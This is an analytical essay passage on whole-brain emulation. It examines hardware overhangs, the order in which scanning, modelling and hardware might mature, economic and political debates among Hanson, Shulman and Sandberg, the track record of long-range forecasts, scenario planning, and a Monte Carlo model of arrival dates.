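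Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, made the general argument about overhangs in the context of AI. They began with a forecast by several well-known researchers: processing power greater than the brain's will be cheap within several decades, the software for human-level AI will follow within two decades of that, so such AI will exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, since having fast computers doesn't mean knowing how to program a mind. In a summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg agreed that software might be the obstacle. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence.

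They then asked what each side of that dispute should expect. If software is easy, human-level AI will arrive as soon as a leading project can afford enough hardware. The project will have little left over for extra copies, so at first the AI will grow only as fast as hardware improves. If software is hard, AI will arrive late, when spare computers are plentiful, and the change will be sudden. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue consistently for a change that is both late and smooth. He added that emulation could have the same problem if neuroscience delayed it.

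Emulation could, though, arrive both late and smoothly. If a working model had to include individual molecules, hardware might be the last of the required technologies to mature, perhaps a century from now, and there would be no overhang. On this argument, a late arrival is dangerous only if computers were already powerful enough to run emulations before the other technologies were ready.

An overhang matters most if emulations can be put to work on emulation itself. The researcher Carl Shulman set out this possibility in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), which was another reply to Hanson. His model is

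ds/dt = h × e(s)

where s is the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in researcher-years, h is the project's hardware (a different h from the halving time above) and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As knowledge grows, e rises, so the same machines hold more researchers.

Suppose 1,000 people worked for ten years to produce the first emulation, which makes s equal to 10,000, and the project has $1 billion of hardware. If hardware was the last technology to arrive, this is enough to run one emulated researcher, who adds 0.01 per cent to the stock of knowledge in a year. If modelling arrived 20 years after the hardware was ready, the project can run a thousand researchers, who add 10 per cent in a year. If it arrived 40 years after, the project can run a million, who double the stock in under four days, even before e starts to rise.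 Shulman concluded that the amount of hardware determines whether improvement is slow or explosive, because each gain in efficiency multiplies the existing workforce.

Shulman's argument is weak where it assumes that a researcher-year is worth the same however it is spent. Sandberg thought software progressed slowly because it depends on rare insights and on experiments that take time, and that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten. If that is why modelling came last, it is odd to assume that a million new researchers would solve the remaining problems in a week. Shulman's argument is stronger for the work immediately after the breakthrough. Making a working emulation cheaper means trying thousands of small changes and checking that the mind is still sane, and researchers can run many such trials at once inside the computers. The argument is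 weaker for anything that needs fresh brain tissue, a new chip factory or another deep idea.

### If scanning comes last

In the third order, modellers have learned from animals how to turn a scan into a working mind, and computers are cheap, but no machine can yet scan a whole human brain. People would have fairly good warning, since emulated animals would exist and anyone could watch the scanners improve from one species to the next. But the first human scan would start a very fast expansion, because nothing else would remain to be invented.

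If scans are expensive and copies are cheap, a few people might supply most of the workforce. Suppose one scan costs $1 billion and the hardware for one emulation costs $1,000. An employer who wants a million workers pays $2 billion if they are all copies of one person, and $101 billion if they are copies of a hundred people. Hanson wrote in 1994 that, under these conditions, the first few people scanned would have more experience than latecomers, lower costs and a proven record, and billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. He suggested that many of the earliest might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if the law made it easier to experiment on their brains.

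Cheap hardware can turn a short lead in calendar time into a long lead in experience. At 100 times human speed, a person scanned six months before a rival has 50 more years of experience when the rival starts. Hanson thought this advantage might have a limit, because an emulation might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a thousand subjective years. Its owners would then go back to a younger saved copy. He also thought that a huge family of near-identical workers might do badly in trades that need creativity but well in trades such as contract law, where clients like to know exactly what they are getting.

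Who controls the first emulations matters more in this order than in the others, because whoever runs the scanner can choose the templates. Shulman imagined a government that scanned only skilled people of proven loyalty. It could test copies of them as harshly as it liked and return them to an earlier saved state whenever their loyalties began to drift. He argued that copies of one template would form a cartel more united than any in history. Hanson replied that a project out for profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He added that twins fight and that people who share an ideology split into factions. His point is fair for emulations left to live their own lives for years, but less convincing for copies whose owner restarts them every month. Hanson also conceded that an economically powerful Stalin might run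 such a project.

Even so, a shortage of templates might not last long. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008), Shulman argued that very small differences in productivity between templates would produce enormous differences in market share, because the more productive worker can always outbid the other for hardware. If a billion emulations each cost $20,000 a year to run, a new template that did the same work with 1 per cent less hardware and power would save $200 billion a year, and a $1 billion scan would pay for itself in two days. With only a million emulations, it would take five years. Expensive scanning therefore limits the choice of templates mainly at the beginning, while the emulated population is small. If the first people scanned are still dominant a generation later, there must be another cause, such as accumulated experience or the ownership of files.

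### Delay, conflict and stolen computers

Hanson argued in 1994 that trying to slow the development of uploading would make things worse. If politicians forbade uploading, some country would eventually allow it unless a world government or a strong treaty prevented it. By then computers would have improved, so copies would be cheaper to make and could run faster. The earliest uploads would have a larger advantage over everyone who came later, which would increase inequality. The change would also be more sudden, which in his view risks military and social instability. He therefore urged researchers to develop uploading faster.

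In a footnote, Hanson contrasted this with nanotechnology. He thought delaying nanotechnology would probably make the transition gentler, because ordinary manufacturing would keep improving and the new machines would be a smaller advance when they arrived. Delay could make the transition to emulation gentler only if ordinary software gradually took over the work that emulations would have done.

His argument applies to delays in scanning or modelling while computers keep getting cheaper. A delay in hardware has the opposite effect, since it shrinks the overhang. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing progress in computer chips as a possible safeguard, but asked who would want to do it. He also noted that institutions might not use a long delay to prepare, because after decades of disappointing results, few would keep up expensive precautions against a breakthrough that nobody expected.

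Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, came to a similar conclusion about timing. They thought the danger probably depends on the order of the research, and that emulation appears safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggested, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also be safer, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. Presumably a stock of finished scans would already be in storage when the first model worked.

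Those two preferences can conflict. If scanning comes before understanding, modelling comes last, and that is the order most likely to make computers cheap before emulation is possible. The best case for Eckersley and Sandberg would be that many scans accumulate quickly, the models follow soon afterwards and computers are still barely adequate. If the models took another 40 years, the benefit of having stored scans of many different people would have to be weighed against hardware that could run a million emulations for every $1 billion spent.

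Eckersley and Sandberg also tied the risk to whether attackers or defenders usually win in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, but they expected it to be more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal. An overhang makes such theft more dangerous, because a thief who seized $1 billion worth of other people's computers could run a single emulation if hardware had come last, but about a million if modelling had come 40 years late. Hanson had already worried about theft of the emulations themselves, since one stolen copy could become millions of slaves hidden in various places.

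The security question also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg thought openness would make the technology safer if emulations' computers can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They leaned tentatively towards the first possibility, and so towards open science and open-source software.

Current research doesn't suggest that hardware will come last. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of both hardware and algorithms. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum memo drawing on the same research, divides the remaining problem into scanning and "functionalization", its word for modelling. The probability of each order is a question for forecasting models, but the gentlest of the three doesn't look like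 the default.

### Would the differences last?

Everything so far concerns the first years. Someone who accepts all of it could still hold that the settled society will be much the same whichever technology comes first, because rivals catch up and a large economy takes time to change.

Hanson made that case in 2008. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than $1 billion. News of even one very expensive success would draw enormous investment into the race. He couldn't think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Different groups might be the first to make an emulation, the first to sell one and the first to make them really cheap. Regulators would have to approve emulations, and customers would have to reorganise their work around them.

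The labour market would also slow things down. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that every job is a little different and that people learn most of what they need from their colleagues. At first nearly all of those colleagues would be human, so an emulation that thought a hundred times faster would spend most of its time waiting for them, and the extra hardware would be wasted. A million new workers would also be a small addition to the billions already in the world.

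Shulman answered that the leader needn't wait for the labour market. Fast emulations could write books, music and games and sell them online without revealing who had made them. The project could spend the proceeds on more hardware for research. Emulated engineers would then improve its emulations, and they would cost far less than the human engineers its rivals had to hire.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. The cost of using an emulated engineer for research is what she could have earned elsewhere. If human engineers earn $100,000 and she costs $1,000 to run, a project that keeps her for itself gives up the chance to rent her out for $100,000, so it has no special advantage in research. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Hanson's argument works for the first few thousand engineers but is weaker for a million, because renting out that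 many would drive down their price. A project that wants to stay secret can't rent them out at all. Shulman pointed out that the rival could also borrow only if lenders trusted governments not to seize the project.

He thought a government would very likely seize the technology. In his view, no American or Chinese president who understood emulation would leave it in private hands, and a state that held a large share of the world's computers could use them to outgrow every rival and then disarm them. Hanson told him this sounded like a "crazy paranoid" rant, and argued that emulation is no more winner-take-all than other technologies that displace competitors by lowering costs, and that wars become more likely when people assume they are coming.

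They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson predicted a short lead because he expected many leaks. Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for months, and that armies keep them for much longer when the people involved believe in the cause. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with Communism, but it kept its secrets from Germany more successfully. A project whose researchers are all copies of a few carefully vetted people might leak less than an ordinary organisation or an army.

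Neither of them could test these claims, but the overhang example helps show where the order would matter. Hanson's estimate of a one-year lead comes from a race in which even the first success may be very expensive. Whether it is reassuring that competitors would catch up within a year depends largely on the size of the overhang. If $1 billion of hardware runs only one emulation, a year's lead is worth very little, but if it runs a million, all faster than people, the same year might be enough to gain a position that rivals could never win back.

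If they do catch up, the effects of the order should mostly fade. Firms would all have access to the same cheap hardware and a growing choice of templates, and wages would head towards the running cost, as Hanson forecast. But if one group uses its lead to end competition, that forecast fails. The group could hold wages up, forbid copying or keep every emulation loyal to itself, and we couldn't predict which from economics alone. The order of the technologies can therefore change the settled society by making such a takeover easier or harder.

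Smaller differences could survive even without a takeover. Hanson allowed that a leading nation might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, and meant this as a limit on how bad things could get. But Britain's lead influenced the language people trade in and the legal systems of dozens of countries long after others had learned to build steam engines.

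## The view that detailed forecasts fail, and the use of scenarios instead

Hanson and his critics disagree about whether the route matters, but they all describe in some detail events that are probably decades away. Others doubt that anyone can usefully describe how emulation will arrive or what society will look like afterwards.

Skeptics of detailed forecasts argue that the route to whole-brain emulation can't be forecast because it depends on discoveries. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no one can predict the growth of scientific knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. Anyone who could say today which missing details will make brain models work would have done much of the modellers' job. Until someone can, a date for the first working model is a guess about how much remains to be discovered.

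Forecasts of the settled society can also fail because people react to them. If voters come to believe that free copying will cut wages by four fifths, they may elect a government that bans it, and the forecast would then be wrong.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe "radical skeptics" who think path dependence and sensitivity to small early differences make long-range forecasting impossible. Such a sceptic could accept the whole argument about the order of the technologies and still use it against forecasting. If a one-year lead can decide who controls the world's emulations, we can't foresee the settled society without foreseeing who will have the lead.

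A longer horizon also leaves more time for something to go wrong. If an event has probability f each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each year of a war, a ban or a rival technology that overturns a forecast's main assumption. The assumption has a 47 per cent chance of surviving 25 years and a 22 per cent chance of surviving 50. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament, similarly complains that so many conditions lie between the present and a distant outcome that the participants' answers read more like an opinion poll than predictions.

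### The arithmetic of combined claims

*The Age of Em* makes hundreds of claims, and Scott Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex notes that it spends two pages on how people in the far future might swear. If a forecast has n independent details, each with probability p, all of them are true with probability p^n. Ten details at 90 per cent each have a 35 per cent chance of all being true, and ten at 80 per cent each have an 11 per cent chance. For fifty details at 90 per cent each, the chance is about 1 in 200.

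Adding detail to a forecast can make it more convincing, even to professionals, while making it less likely to be true. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone.

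But multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the details are independent. If we know only that each of ten details has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true could be anything from zero to 90 per cent. It is zero if there is always exactly one false detail, and 90 per cent if the details are either all true or all false.

Many of Hanson's details depend on the same assumptions, so they would fail together. Suppose ten details all require open competition, which has an 85 per cent chance of lasting. If it lasts, each detail has an independent 94 per cent chance of being true, and if it doesn't, they are all false. Each detail then has an overall probability of about 80 per cent, as before, but the chance that all ten are true is 46 per cent instead of 11.

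On average, about eight of the ten details come true whether they are independent or rest on a shared assumption. With a shared assumption, though, usually nine or ten come true and occasionally none do. Caplan's check of five pages suggests that the book's details are somewhat dependent in this way, since half of his disagreements came from one premise about what kind of person gets copied.

Not every reader needs every detail to be right. Someone who protects her savings against falling wages is unaffected if Hanson is wrong about swearing. The arithmetic is a strong objection to treating the book as a picture of what will happen, but a much weaker one to expecting most of it to be roughly right.

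Hanson argues that because his forecasts are conditional, he doesn't need to know when emulations will arrive or which of the required technologies will come last. He gives his analysis a 30 per cent chance of being useful if its key assumptions hold, and 10 per cent overall. If it were useless whenever those assumptions failed, these estimates would imply that he gives them about one chance in three.

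This is a fair defence against the complaint that he can't know the route. But the probabilities of the details he derives from his assumptions still multiply, and the forecast is only as relevant as those assumptions. Hanson assumed, for example, that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. He had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate, the rest would take centuries. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years.

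### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The arithmetic depends on how reliable a typical detail is, and researchers have tried to measure this by grading old forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) reports how eight experts each rated every forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", which meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45 per cent passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016).

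The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. They also separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, and would apparently have bet on some of them at odds of five to one. Muehlhauser infers that they must have put the chance of each of the main 100 above 83 per cent, and so were hugely overconfident. If each forecast really has a 45 per cent chance of coming true, independently of the others, ten of them would all come true about once in 3,000 times.

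Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result. They collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from work published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army graded each forecast from 0 to 1, giving partial credit, and the average was 0.76. A forecast earned full marks if, by 2020, any developed country had tested a working system, put it on sale or begun using it, even experimentally.

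The study has weaknesses that could make the forecasts look either less or more accurate than they were. Kott and Perconti made the test stricter by removing the forecasters' caveats, so a claim that a weapon might exist if research went well became a claim that it would exist. But they also left out statements too vague to grade, and they didn't count important technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them. They regard this last omission as perhaps the more serious limitation. It also matters for emulation, because a forecaster can be right about everything she mentions and still miss the invention that changes the outcome.

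Kott and Perconti contrast their figure with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Fye's team allowed an error in the predicted date of up to 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon, so a forecast made 20 years ahead had to come true between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. People seem to be much better at predicting what engineers will be able to build than when they will be able to build it.

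This makes it hard to predict the order in which scanning, modelling and hardware will be ready, since the order depends on the dates. If a forecaster expects sufficient hardware in 30 years and working models in 35, but the hardware takes 38 years and the models take 26, both forecasts succeed by Fye's standard even though the models arrived first.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and described the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). None of the three was a professional forecaster, and he chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. Arb Research, a small consultancy, searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions, nearly all for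 at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right, and Heinlein about 35 per cent.

Karnofsky called the three "mediocre" as a group, but not hopeless. He was impressed by how unobvious some of Asimov's correct predictions were, whereas one of Heinlein's was that nobody would have invented time travel. Such differences in difficulty make every percentage in this literature hard to interpret, because a forecaster can raise her score by making safer predictions, and no one knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored on the same questions. In his 2019 survey for Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser adds that many old forecasts are too vague to grade.

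### Trends and social consequences

Accuracy differed greatly between subjects. Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, while those in every other field were below about 50 per cent. Kott and Perconti similarly found that forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

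Albright's explanation was that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for some time, so a forecaster only had to extend the trend. Population forecasts can work the same way. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

Several of Hanson's own examples of successful forecasting, which Alexander quotes, are of this type. The costs of batteries and solar cells tend to follow a power law,

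C = C₁ × N^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, N is the total number produced so far and b measures how quickly manufacturers learn. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. Hanson also cites a review of about a thousand technology forecasts by Charbonneau and colleagues, who found them significantly more accurate than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. Charbonneau was also one of the researchers on Fye's study, with its 14 per cent success rate, so this evidence is less reassuring than it sounds.

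Hanson's list also includes *The Year 2000*, John Watkins's predictions from 1900, and Xanadu, a project to link documents by computer that Hanson took part in from 1984 to 1993. He says its members correctly anticipated many key aspects of the World Wide Web. Xanadu is the most relevant case because its members were reasoning about how people would use a technology that didn't yet exist in that form, though Hanson is describing his own team's successes.

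Alexander objected that, apart from Watkins's, all these forecasts looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and that most were simple estimates rather than descriptions of a society. He has a point, because someone could correctly predict the price of a computer in 2050 without predicting who will own it or what the law will let its owner run on it.

Forecasts of social effects have a worse record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about technology's effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Expertise made little difference. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its writer's reading rather than a systematic count, gives the same impression: futurists judge fairly well what will be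 feasible, but they expect it too soon and show little ability to foresee its long-term social consequences. Kott and Perconti's higher scores don't contradict this, because their study deliberately excluded forecasts of how armies would fight.

Some social forecasts do succeed. In a study that Kott and Perconti summarise, forecasters in 1981 said which of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in 20.

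The best evidence on long-range political forecasting comes from Philip Tetlock and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. He chose things that change slowly because nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead. The team scored each forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

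On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than other forecasters, averaging 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a formula that was given the actual frequency of such changes in advance. On borders, their knowledge gave them no advantage. They scored 0.097 against 0.092 for everyone else, and errors grew two and a half times faster as the horizon lengthened. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the participants answered quickly. Still, the specialists' results on nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with the claim that all political forecasting fails at long range. A plausible reason for the difference is that building a bomb takes a large technical programme, which outsiders can often detect years before a test, while a single election or war can move a border.

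If emulation resembles these cases, forecasts should be most accurate about hardware prices, less accurate about what scanners will be able to do, and least accurate about which governments will restrict copying. The wage forecast is harder to place in this order because it is a claim about society but follows from a specific economic mechanism. None of the graded collections separates forecasts derived from economic theory from general impressions of the future, so the poor record on social effects is a reason for caution about the wage forecast but does not test it directly.

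### Scenario analysis

People who distrust forecasts still have to make plans, and many use scenarios. Muehlhauser notes that some writers call Kahn a father of scenario analysis. Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, where he wrote accounts of how a war might begin and develop. He later co-founded the Hudson Institute. He and Wiener said their book *The Year 2000* wasn't an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, though it contains hundreds of statements that look like predictions.

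Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, brought the method into business. His team's first scenarios only combined obvious uncertainties, and managers found them of little use. He then concentrated on separating what was bound to happen from what was still open. He compared this to predicting floods on the lower Ganges days ahead, after heavy rain in the upper basin. By 1972 his team had concluded that oil-exporting countries would be able and willing to force up prices. When the price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Shell's managers had already thought about what they would do.

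In the version of scenario planning that most planners now learn, a group starts from a decision it must make and lists the forces that could affect the result. It ranks them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are. Forces that matter but are fairly certain go into every scenario. The two that are both important and very uncertain become the axes of a grid, and the group writes a consistent scenario for each corner. It then chooses early signs that would show which corner the world is heading towards.

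Every emulation scenario would include the ease of copying. The order in which the technologies arrive and the law on copying are both uncertain and important, so they make reasonable axes. In the grid below, "licensed" means that running an additional copy requires a public authority's permission.

| | Copying unrestricted | Copying licensed |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware last** | *Slow squeeze.* Emulations start out dearer than human workers and undercut them one trade at a time as computers get cheaper. People have years to move their savings into capital. | *Rationed labour.* A few large computing centres run all the emulations, and inspectors can count them. Wages stay above the running cost, and governments argue over who gets the difference. |
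| **Modelling last** | *Flood.* Existing computers can run a very large workforce as soon as one model works. Wages fall before legislatures have met to discuss it. | *Leaky dam.* The law is strict, but suitable computers are everywhere. Governments must either search private machines or tolerate illegal copies. |

Describing each corner of the grid in detail raises questions that a general discussion of regulation might miss. In the earlier example of a treaty limiting copies, a licence for one copy would be worth about $20,000 a year, the gap between the wage and the running cost. If the authority gives licences to companies, their shareholders get that money, whereas taxpayers get it if the licences are auctioned. The grid doesn't determine whether "rationed labour" is a society in which most humans live off public revenue or one in which a few firms own nearly everything.

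The scenarios also have different early signs. If hardware is the last technology to mature, researchers should be able to run an emulated mouse that behaves like the original, but only on the largest computers. If modelling is the last, complete maps of mammal brains will accumulate while the models built from them keep failing. Laws requiring the owners of large computing centres to register them, or a treaty with inspections, would suggest that licensing is coming. Court rulings that treat an emulation's file as ordinary software would suggest that it is not.

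A planner can then look for actions that help in several corners. Registering large computing centres early makes a licence system more practical, and little is lost if lawmakers never create one. Moving savings into assets that hold their value when wages fall, as Hanson advised in 1994, would help people in all four corners, though those in "Flood" would have to do it before the breakthrough.

The axes aren't independent, because licensing is easier to enforce when suitable computers are scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that hardware has a 30 per cent chance of coming last, modelling has the other 70 per cent, and governments license copying successfully half the time in the first case but only a fifth of the time in the second. "Rationed labour" then has a probability of 15 per cent. Treating the axes as independent would mean multiplying 30 per cent by the overall chance of licensing,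 29 per cent, which gives only about 9 per cent. The grid is easy to remember because it has just two axes, but it leaves out possibilities, such as worlds in which scanning comes last.

### Do scenarios work?

The usual evidence that scenarios work is Shell's experience, but that is only one company, and the story is told largely by people who took part. Many firms have since used the method, and we hear much less about the scenarios that made no difference. Scenarios are also hard to test. Nobody claims that any one of them will come true, so a planner who wrote four can usually point afterwards to the one that came closest.

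Some defenders reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Kott and Perconti cite an argument by Rowe and Wright that the agreement people reach while producing a forecast may be worth more than the forecast itself. That could be true for a company whose managers have to act together. Agreement is less helpful to a reader deciding whether a law on copying is worth drafting now, because she still needs some idea of how likely each scenario is.

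Scenario exercises can make it harder to judge how likely each outcome is. *Expert Political judgment*, on jasoncollins.blog, explains that Tetlock's long study of political experts asked them to rate three possible outcomes of each event, using points that had to add up to ten. In separate exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan, Tetlock had experts imagine many ways events could develop and judge how likely each was. Their probabilities rose until they added up to more than one, which is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes. Experts who were generally more open-minded, and who had made better forecasts elsewhere, were more prone to this error.

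The cause seems to be that people find any future easier to believe once they have imagined how it might come about. Suppose a group gives licensing a 40 per cent chance and unrestricted copying 60. It then imagines three ways to reach each outcome and gives each of the six a 25 per cent chance, for a total of 150 per cent. Dividing every figure by 1.5 would bring the total back to 100, but would raise licensing from 40 to 50 per cent, although the group had learned nothing new about it. The group could avoid this by first settling the probabilities of the two outcomes, then dividing each probability among the three ways of reaching that outcome.

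Shell's planners wanted managers to take unfamiliar futures seriously, and inflated probabilities may help with that. But inflated probabilities are a serious problem if a government uses them to decide how much to spend on each danger.

### One detailed baseline or several thin scenarios

Hanson worked out a single future at length. He wanted to avoid thinking about the future too abstractly, and Alexander quotes his hope that the result would read more like a history text or business casebook than like science fiction. This detail helps uncover consequences that a planner writing one paragraph for each corner of a scenario grid would probably miss. For example, to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, an hour's flight would feel like about 40 days. Such emulations would rarely travel and would want to be close to the people they deal with, so Hanson expects most of them to live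 in a few dense city-states. If he is right, inspectors would have fewer places to watch, which would make licensing more practical than it first appears.

A detailed baseline is also easier to criticise. Caplan could open the book at random and say which claims he rejected, but "Slow squeeze" is too short to make many claims that a critic could reject.

The weakness of a single baseline is that readers come to treat it as the forecast, even if they have read about its assumptions in the introduction. After 400 pages about a world of open competition, they may find it hard to take seriously a world where emulations are licensed. Nobody has written a comparably detailed book about emulations under strict licensing. Four short accounts are probably a better guide than one detailed one for a legislator or investor who has to act before knowing which technology will come last, provided she doesn't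 judge how likely each account is by how vivid it is.

A forecaster can combine the two methods by keeping the detailed baseline and changing one assumption at a time. With five assumptions that could each go either way, this takes six versions instead of the 32 in a full grid, and it shows which assumptions most of the conclusions depend on. But it misses effects that appear only when two assumptions change together. If Hanson's baseline has unrestricted copying and computers that are only just adequate, changing the law alone gives "Rationed labour" and changing the order alone gives "Flood". Neither scenario would include the problem of enforcing licences when suitable computers are everywhere.

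## Can models predict which technology comes last, and when?

In 2014, Sandberg used a Monte Carlo simulation to study when emulation might arrive. This method varies all the assumptions together, thousands of times, so it covers more possible futures than changing one or two by hand. In his model, each required technology has a range of possible dates, and the computer picks a date at random from each range. Each set of picks makes one imaginary history, in which emulation arrives when the slowest technology does. After 100,000 histories, Sandberg could count how often each technology came last and how often emulation had arrived by a given year.

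He warned that the ranges were largely his own guesses. The model can't be more reliable than those guesses, but it shows how much some of them matter.

### How the model builds a history

The computer first picks a level of detail from a bell curve. The curve is centred around level 5 on the eleven-level scale, which corresponds to detailed models of cells' electrical activity, and has a spread of about one level. The level picked determines how many parts the model must track and how much computing each needs, which together give the total computing requirement, C.

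Next comes the project's budget for computers, B, which lies between $1 million and $1 billion. Every factor of ten is equally likely, so a project has the same chance of having $1–10 million as $100 million to $1 billion. Hardware is ready in the first year t when

M(t) × B ≥ C

where M(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys in that year. To project M(t), Sandberg took historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006, drew a random sample from them and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. He drew a new sample for each history, so computing improves at a different rate in each one.

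Scanning and modelling both start when serious research does, at a random point in the 30 years after 2014. Sandberg regarded scanning as engineering on the scale of the Human Genome Project, so he gave it an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, turning any negative durations positive. Modelling was the hardest to estimate, and he gave it a standard deviation of 30 years. The arrival date is then

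T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_modelling)

Here is one history worked by hand, with round numbers. Suppose the computer picks a level of detail that needs 10²² operations a second and a budget of $100 million, so the project needs 10¹⁴ operations a second for each dollar. For simplicity, this example replaces the S-curve with a steady trend in which a dollar bought 10⁹ operations a second in 2014 and buys twice as much every two years. The project needs a 100,000-fold improvement over 2014, which takes 16.6 doublings, or about 33 years, so the hardware is ready in 2047.

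Suppose also that research starts in 2026, scanning takes 14 years and modelling takes 37. The scanner works in 2040 and the model in 2063, so modelling comes last and emulation arrives that year. By then computers have had 16 more years to get cheaper, so the $100 million runs about 250 emulations instead of one.

If computing power per dollar doubles every three years instead of two, the hardware isn't ready until 2064, which makes it the last technology to arrive. At that point, $100 million is enough to run a single emulation. The arrival date is one year later, but there is no longer a hardware overhang.

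### What the model found

Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical data on computing, and also with a plain exponential curve that never levels off.

| Hardware trend | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Never enough hardware | Hardware last | Modelling last | Scanning last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data, S-curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% | 35% | 8% |
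| Nordhaus's data, S-curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None, given enough time | Usually | Seldom | Seldom |

The dates describe only the histories in which emulation arrives. In the main version, a fifth of the histories never get enough hardware, so the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40 per cent, not 50. With the Nordhaus data, the chance by 2059 is about 25 per cent. Sandberg said that nobody should take the failure rate as a serious estimate, and he assumed that the modelling problem has a solution. Others tend to drop these conditions when they repeat the number. For example, a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), gives emulation about a 50 per cent chance by 2064 and credits the estimate to the 2008 roadmap, but doesn't mention that the figure assumes emulation eventually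 arrives.

Changing the dataset moved the median by only five years, but it changed which technology most often came last. The first versions of Sandberg's paper used data that the economist William Nordhaus had published in 2001. Modelling came last about half the time with those data, and hardware did with the later data.

The two datasets agree more than these shares suggest. The shares must leave out the failed histories, because hardware comes last in only 32 per cent of cases with Nordhaus's data, although 51 per cent of histories never get enough of it. If we count those failures too, hardware was the obstacle in about 65 per cent of histories with Koh and Magee's data and 67 per cent with Nordhaus's. The datasets differ mainly on whether slow hardware delays emulation or prevents it. But a society of emulations can exist only in the histories that succeed, and in those the most common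 order in which the technologies arrive still depends on the dataset.

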